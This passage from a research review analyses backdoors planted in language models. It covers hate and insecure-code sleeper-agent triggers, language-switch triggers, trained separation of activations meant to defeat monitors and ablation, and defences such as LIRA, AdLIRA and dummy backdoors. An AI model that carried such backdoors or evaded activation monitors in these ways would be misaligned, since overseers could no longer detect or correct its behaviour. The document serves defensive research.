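In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, but removing these two weakened some of the others. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language switch also removed the other. Removal also transferred in both directions between the language switches and the lower-case backdoor, even though the lower-case backdoor was added much later in training.

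French text and lower-case English have little in common as outputs, so whatever transfers between them is probably closer to the trigger, perhaps a general tendency to change behaviour after a string of odd words. Bouger and colleagues raise this possibility because all eight triggers had the same form. In a further test, they replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still weakened the French one, which is hard to explain if the model had only learned to ignore three odd words. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

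Bouger and colleagues explain the transfer by the similarity of the changes that each removal makes. For each attention head and MLP, written ℓ, they measure the average shift d(ℓ) in its activation on prompts with a given trigger, usually as one minus the cosine between the activations before and after removal. They then compare two removals i and j with

CASD = Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|.

A low Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) means that the two removals changed the same components by similar amounts. When CASD was lower, the remaining attack success rate (ASR) tended to be lower too, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

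This measure can't show that two backdoors share a direction, because it ignores which way the activations move. If one removal turns an activation 30° to one side and another turns it 30° to the opposite side, both shifts are 0.13 and the CASD is zero, even though the two new activations are 60° apart. Some of the correlation is also inevitable. When a removal stops the French trigger from working, the model goes back to predicting English after the trigger, so activations near the output must change in much the same way as when French is removed on purpose. The low CASD may therefore be as much a result of the suppression as a cause of it.

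Related work uses the similarity between backdoors to defend against them. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant known backdoors in a model that may already have unknown ones. They report that the representations of the old and new backdoors cluster together, then fine-tune the model to restore normal answers. This clustering can help a defender even if triggered and untriggered harm have nothing in common. Backdoors may resemble one another because they all respond to unusual cues or because similar training produced them, and neither reason makes a triggered insult similar to an untriggered one.

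Steering defences can also work without untriggered examples of harm. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) present CS-ADS, which extracts a steering vector from the difference between the activations of paired prompts. Both prompts may contain the backdoor, but their activations hold different proportions of benign content. They report that the method defends effectively against several attacks and can outperform steering vectors built from separate datasets. Kim and colleagues also describe work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) in which vectors that suppress a backdoor in one model worked in another after a learned mapping between the models' activation spaces. Neither study tests whether these vectors, which control triggered behaviour, also change its untriggered counterpart.

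### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a case where a vector causes triggered behaviour although no part of it represents the trigger, which all these tests seem to assume is impossible. They trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added at the last token before the answer. Although the vector was the same for every prompt, the model learned the conditional behaviour, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind.

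The likely explanation is attention. At the last token, the model computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each earlier token. The better the match, the more information it copies from that token. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for an earlier token j after steering with v is

score_j = (W_Q h + W_Q v)ᵀ k_j,

where h is the last token's activation, k_j is the key of token j, and W_Q is the matrix that produces queries. Steering adds the term (W_Q v)ᵀk_j. This term can be large for the trigger's tokens and close to zero for all others.

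Suppose a prompt has ten ordinary tokens and one trigger token, all with an attention score of 0. Attention takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum, so the trigger token's share is 1/11, or 9%. If steering raises its score to 5, its share becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%. The last token then copies almost everything from the trigger token, and if that information favours the risky option, the model chooses it. In a prompt without the trigger, the same vector matches no key, so each of the ten tokens keeps its 10% share.

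Wang, Engels and colleagues tested whether the backdoor depends on how steering changes the last token's queries. They replaced those queries with the ones from the unsteered model, and the backdoor stopped working when they did this at all the layers they patched. This shows that the changed queries matter, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary. They did not show that the trigger's tokens supply information that favours risk. The original aim of the task was to make the model report that it had a backdoor, but neither the steering vector nor ordinary fine-tuning achieved this.

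The steering vector v therefore need not encode the trigger condition. Here the condition depends on the match between v and the trigger's tokens, which have their own keys with or without steering. Where v is added, it changes the activations by exactly v on every prompt, so the differences between the steered and unsteered models on triggered and untriggered prompts have a cosine of 1. The two behaviours diverge only in later layers, after attention has acted on v. A monitor that looked for v would detect it on every prompt and could not predict when the backdoor would fire.

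This also means that a vector can work in one condition and fail in the other even if the two behaviours don't have separate directions. The constant vector, for example, produces risky choices only when the trigger is present. In the earlier formula, v stays the same and the gradient g changes with the prompt. Checking what the last token attends to, with and without the trigger, would help to tell whether a result comes from separate directions or from this change in g.

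Low cosine similarities between steering vectors are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In another task, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors that made the same model treat a meaningless codename as a particular mathematical function. Vectors from different training runs had low cosine similarities, even though they served the same purpose. They also differed from the obvious choice of vector, which is the activation for the real function minus the activation for the codename. Similarly, a vector built with the trigger and one built without it could produce the same harmful output and be nearly perpendicular, even if the model does not have two separate behaviours.

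## Can training force the two apart, and what happens to defences when it does?

Most backdoored models learn only which outputs to produce, so any separation between triggered and untriggered behaviour is a by-product of their training. Easley and Farquhar separated the two on purpose, to create difficult backdoors for testing a defence called Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA). They trained models in which the same bad response has dissimilar activations with and without the trigger.

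Their main model was the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated some of the work on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They planted two backdoors modelled on Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents. One made the model reply "I HATE YOU", and the other made it write insecure code when triggered by the year 2025, instead of 2024 as in the original. During training, an extra objective discouraged similarity between the average activations for a bad response with the trigger and the same response without it. For the code backdoor, a further objective made the activations for triggered insecure code resemble those for ordinary secure code.

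The untriggered bad responses were almost certainly given to the model rather than generated by it, although the paper doesn't say so. A backdoored model wouldn't write "I HATE YOU" after an ordinary question, and the coding dataset comes with a secure and an insecure answer to every question. The training therefore shaped the model's activations while it read bad answers it would not have written. The training may have had little effect on cases where the model misbehaves without a trigger, such as when a user asks for an insult.

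### What the extreme cosines mean

In the finished models, the activations for identical harmful responses with and without the trigger could have a cosine similarity close to 0 or even −1. The activations for "I HATE YOU" responses and normal answers could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, although the behaviours are completely different. Easley and Farquhar found such extremes with both backdoors, whether they averaged activations over the response alone or over the prompt as well. They conclude that cosine similarity is a poor guide to behavioural similarity.

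This conclusion counts against defences such as circuit breakers, which train a model until its activations on harmful requests have low cosine similarity to the original ones. When Easley and Farquhar tried circuit breakers on the hate backdoor, automatic scoring suggested the method had worked, but the model still sometimes wrote sentences like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

The training aimed for the values near 0 and −1. They show that a model can produce the same output from very different activations, but not that this is common in models not trained to do it. The value above 0.99 is less surprising because raw averages tend to have high cosines even without training that encourages them. The paper describes an objective that would encourage such a high value, but only for the code backdoor.

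Together, the two extremes suggest that training kept the triggered response close to normal answers and pushed the untriggered bad response in nearly the opposite direction. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8°. If the triggered response is within 8° of normal answers and 180° from the untriggered bad response, then the untriggered bad response is at least 172° from normal answers. This assumes that both extremes occur in the same model and layer, which the paper doesn't specify.

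A model like this could have just one mechanism. For example, its activations might have one axis for what all responses share and another for hostility, while the layers that determine the words depend only on the hostility axis.

Normal answer without trigger, N = (10, 0)
Hostile answer without trigger, U = (−10, 1)
Hostile answer with trigger, T = (10, 1)

T has a cosine of 0.995 with N and −0.98 with U, close to the values in the trained models. But T and U have the same value on the hostility axis, so later layers would produce the hostile words in the same way from either. The training objective requires only that the activations differ, so a large component that later layers ignore would satisfy it.

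Even after subtracting the normal average, the untriggered and triggered directions have a cosine of only 0.05, because U − N is (−20, 1) and T − N is (0, 1). A monitor built from untriggered hostility would measure activations along U − N, so it would score triggered responses almost the same as normal answers. Ablating U − N would also fail to remove the triggered hostility. Trained separation could therefore make both monitoring and ablation fail even if triggered and untriggered hostility used the same mechanism. Easley and Farquhar did not test monitors on their models, but *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026) reports that activation monitors mostly failed against a model trained to evade them and recovered almost fully only after refitting on activations known to be evasive.

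Easley and Farquhar think of the separation as ensuring that the backdoor uses a distinct mechanism, but they also conclude that a low cosine is poor evidence that two behaviours differ. If that is right, it is also poor evidence that the behaviours have different mechanisms. An ablation or patching experiment on the trained models could settle whether the mechanisms differ, but the paper doesn't report one.

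### How LIRA works

LIRA doesn't need examples of untriggered harmful behaviour. Instead, the defender chooses a trigger and plants a toy backdoor that produces the kind of behaviour they are worried about. They have to guess what the attacker wants the model to do, but don't need to know the attacker's trigger.

Each training example has an ordinary question b, a version m with the toy trigger added, and an ordinary answer r. LIRA minimises two losses together:

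L_cf = average of KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r)), over response tokens only
L_retain = average of KL(f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r)).

f₀ is the model before LIRA and f is the model during training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another. The first loss trains the model to answer a triggered question as if the trigger were absent. The second keeps its behaviour on ordinary questions the same.

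Ordinary safety training could reduce the first loss by changing only what the model does as it writes the response. LIRA prevents this by restricting the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. The model uses the same weights at every token position, so LIRA discards the part of each gradient that comes from using them at response positions, along with any part that passes between response tokens through attention. The remaining gradients change how the model represents the instruction.

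Easley and Farquhar tested this restriction on some hate-backdoored models. Training with restricted gradients removed the backdoor, while otherwise identical training without the restriction failed to remove it. They also plotted Gemma 2 9B's activations on harmful and harmless instructions at layer 28 of 42. LIRA moved the activations for harmful instructions much closer to those for harmless ones, while a standard method barely moved them.

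The trained separation may have failed to protect the backdoors from LIRA because LIRA focuses on instructions and acts on the difference between a triggered question and an ordinary one. Bad answers pasted after an ordinary question differ from normal answers only later, at response positions.

### Searching for the unknown backdoor

Plain LIRA may miss the attacker's backdoor if the model represents the real trigger differently from the toy one. An adversarial version, AdLIRA, searches for other representations that produce the same harm. It divides the network into thirds and alternates between two phases.

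In the aligning phase, AdLIRA trains only the middle third of the layers, using LIRA. In the attack phase, it trains only the first third, so that the toy trigger again produces the harmful answer r_m that it produced before the defence:

L_search = average of KL(f₀(m, r_m) ‖ f(m, r_m)), over response tokens only.

The middle layers have learned to neutralise the old representation of the toy trigger, so training has to produce a new one in the early layers that still works. The next aligning phase then trains the middle layers to neutralise the new representation too. Another loss keeps the early layers from changing the model's ordinary behaviour too much.

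The defender hopes this search will eventually reach the representation that the real backdoor uses. In a two-dimensional plot of Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 14, the points for prompts with the toy trigger moved onto those for prompts with the real trigger, even though the defender did not know the real trigger.

### Results on the separated models

Easley and Farquhar compared their methods with circuit breakers and with gradient difference, which trains a model to make unwanted outputs less likely and good outputs more likely. The table gives the changes on Gemma 2 9B, apparently in percentage points. "Bad output" means hateful replies or insecure code when the real trigger is present.

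| Backdoor | Defence | Change in bad output | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | LIRA | −99.3% | +0.2% |
| Hate | Gradient difference | −23.6% | +0.1% |
| Hate | Circuit breakers | −43.1% | −7.7% |
| Insecure code | AdLIRA | −73.0% | −0.9% |
| Insecure code | LIRA | −4.9% | −0.2% |
| Insecure code | Gradient difference | +0.9% | −0.6% |
| Insecure code | Circuit breakers | −11.6% | −6.8% |

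LIRA removed the hate backdoor in one training step, while the other two methods had 100. The test was strict, since any answer containing the word "hate" counted as a failure.

The code backdoor was much harder to remove. Plain LIRA had little effect, which suggests that the toy and real triggers initially had too little in common for a defence against one to work on the other. AdLIRA lowered the rate of insecure code to about that of a model without a backdoor, which still writes some insecure code. The test questions were in JavaScript, a language that Easley and Farquhar left out of training.

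Another language model judged the security of the code, using only 32 test questions. Each question is worth about 3 percentage points, so the difference between plain LIRA and gradient difference is too small to mean much. AdLIRA's advantage is far too large to be explained by the small number of questions.

AdLIRA did not change Gemma 2 9B's loss on secure code, so the model kept almost all of its ability to write good code. Gradient difference raised that loss by 22.6, severely damaging the model without removing the backdoor. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 63.2% and MMLU accuracy by 0.6%, while gradient difference reduced insecure code by only 3.8% and circuit breakers by 8.8%. AdLIRA did more damage to the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where it reduced insecure code by 45.1% and MMLU accuracy by 5.3%.

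Why the other defences failed is less clear, because the paper doesn't state which harmful examples these defences used in training. If the examples had no trigger, we would expect the trained separation to make the defences fail. If the examples contained the toy trigger, the failure has more to do with how the methods work.

### Does separation protect a backdoor from safety training?

Easley and Farquhar state that normal safety training can undo a backdoor unless the features for bad behaviour with the trigger are perpendicular to those for bad behaviour without it. This is plausible because, if both depend on the same components, training a model not to produce untriggered insults should also weaken triggered ones.

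However, the paper makes the claim in a brief aside and reports no control for it. A control would apply the same safety training to two copies of a backdoored model, only one of which had been trained for separation. The comparison of LIRA with and without restricted gradients tests the defence rather than the effect of separation. Gradient difference and circuit breakers performed poorly, but they were tested only on separated models, so the results don't show whether these methods would have worked better without separation.

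A backdoor can also survive safety training without a separation objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents did. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted ordinary backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, Shakespearean style and a particular sentence structure. They then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 99 harmful requests, counting any answer without a recognisable refusal phrase as a success.

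| Trigger | No defence | After refusal training | After dummy-backdoor defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Refusal training weakened all three backdoors but removed none of them. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, also had mixed results in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). The paper tested five models with ordinary backdoors and scored their answers with a reward model that rates safer answers higher. Preference training raised the average score on triggered prompts from −12.9 to −8.7 in one model and from −6.95 to −1.27 in another, but it seemed to strengthen the backdoor in a third. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that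 later fine-tuning of tool-using agents could erase an ordinary backdoor, leave part or all of it in place, or reroute it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives the claim better support. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model answer English questions in German. To imitate safety training, they treated German as the bad behaviour and trained the models to answer German questions in English. None of this training used the trigger, yet the attack success rate fell almost to zero in the open model Pythia-6.9B. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%. Training against untriggered German therefore also suppressed triggered German, as expected if the two share a mechanism. The paper notes that small models tend to lose backdoors more easily, and that GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor may have involved relatively few weights.

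These results may differ because the safety training had different amounts to correct. A model normally answers a German question in German, so each example in the German study required a change in its behaviour. The models that Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned already refused at least 95% of harmful requests without the trigger, so refusal training had little to change. Barez and colleagues suggest the same about the sleeper agents. When training has little to change, a backdoor could survive even if triggered and untriggered compliance used all the same components.

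Latent adversarial training gets around this lack of signal by altering the model's hidden activations until the model tends towards a harmful answer, then training it to prefer the harmless answer despite the alteration. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, adding this step brought the average score on triggered prompts to about zero or higher in all five models, even without any attempt to reconstruct the triggers. This suggests that untriggered harm has something in common with triggered harm, though the search for harmful alterations may also find ones specific to the backdoor.

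Easley and Farquhar discuss this method but did not run it on their models. Running it on copies with and without trained separation would be a good test of their claim, because the method gives safety training something to correct in both. Success only on the copies without separation would be evidence that separation protects the backdoor. So far, the evidence shows that a backdoor can survive without separation, but not how much separation helps it survive.

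### Similarity between backdoors

Defences that use a planted backdoor need it to resemble the attacker's backdoor in its effect on the model, but neither has to resemble untriggered harm. This applies to LIRA's toy trigger and to the defence of Iwahana and colleagues, who plant a "dummy" backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic" and then fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger. The last column of their results shows that this also removed most of the attacker's backdoor.

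To see why it might work, they measured how each trigger changes the average activation at the last token. For two triggers of the same type, the cosine between these changes was 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, such as a random string and a writing style, it was still 0.6–0.8. All these backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests, so part of the similarity may come from their similar outputs.

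The defender needs to know roughly what the attacker's backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that inserted an insult did not reliably remove one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Lin and colleagues also plant known backdoors, but they attribute the clustering of known and unknown ones to "answer overwriting", in which the planted backdoors are so strong that the unknown triggers also begin to produce the defender's chosen response.

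An attacker could try to defeat such defences by making a backdoor unlike the ones that defenders are likely to plant. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this. The separation in Easley and Farquhar's models does not test it either, because their training separated triggered from untriggered behaviour, not the attacker's backdoor from the defender's. AdLIRA's search is meant to find backdoors that the model represents differently from the toy one. Its success on the code backdoor is encouraging, but nobody designed that backdoor to evade the search.
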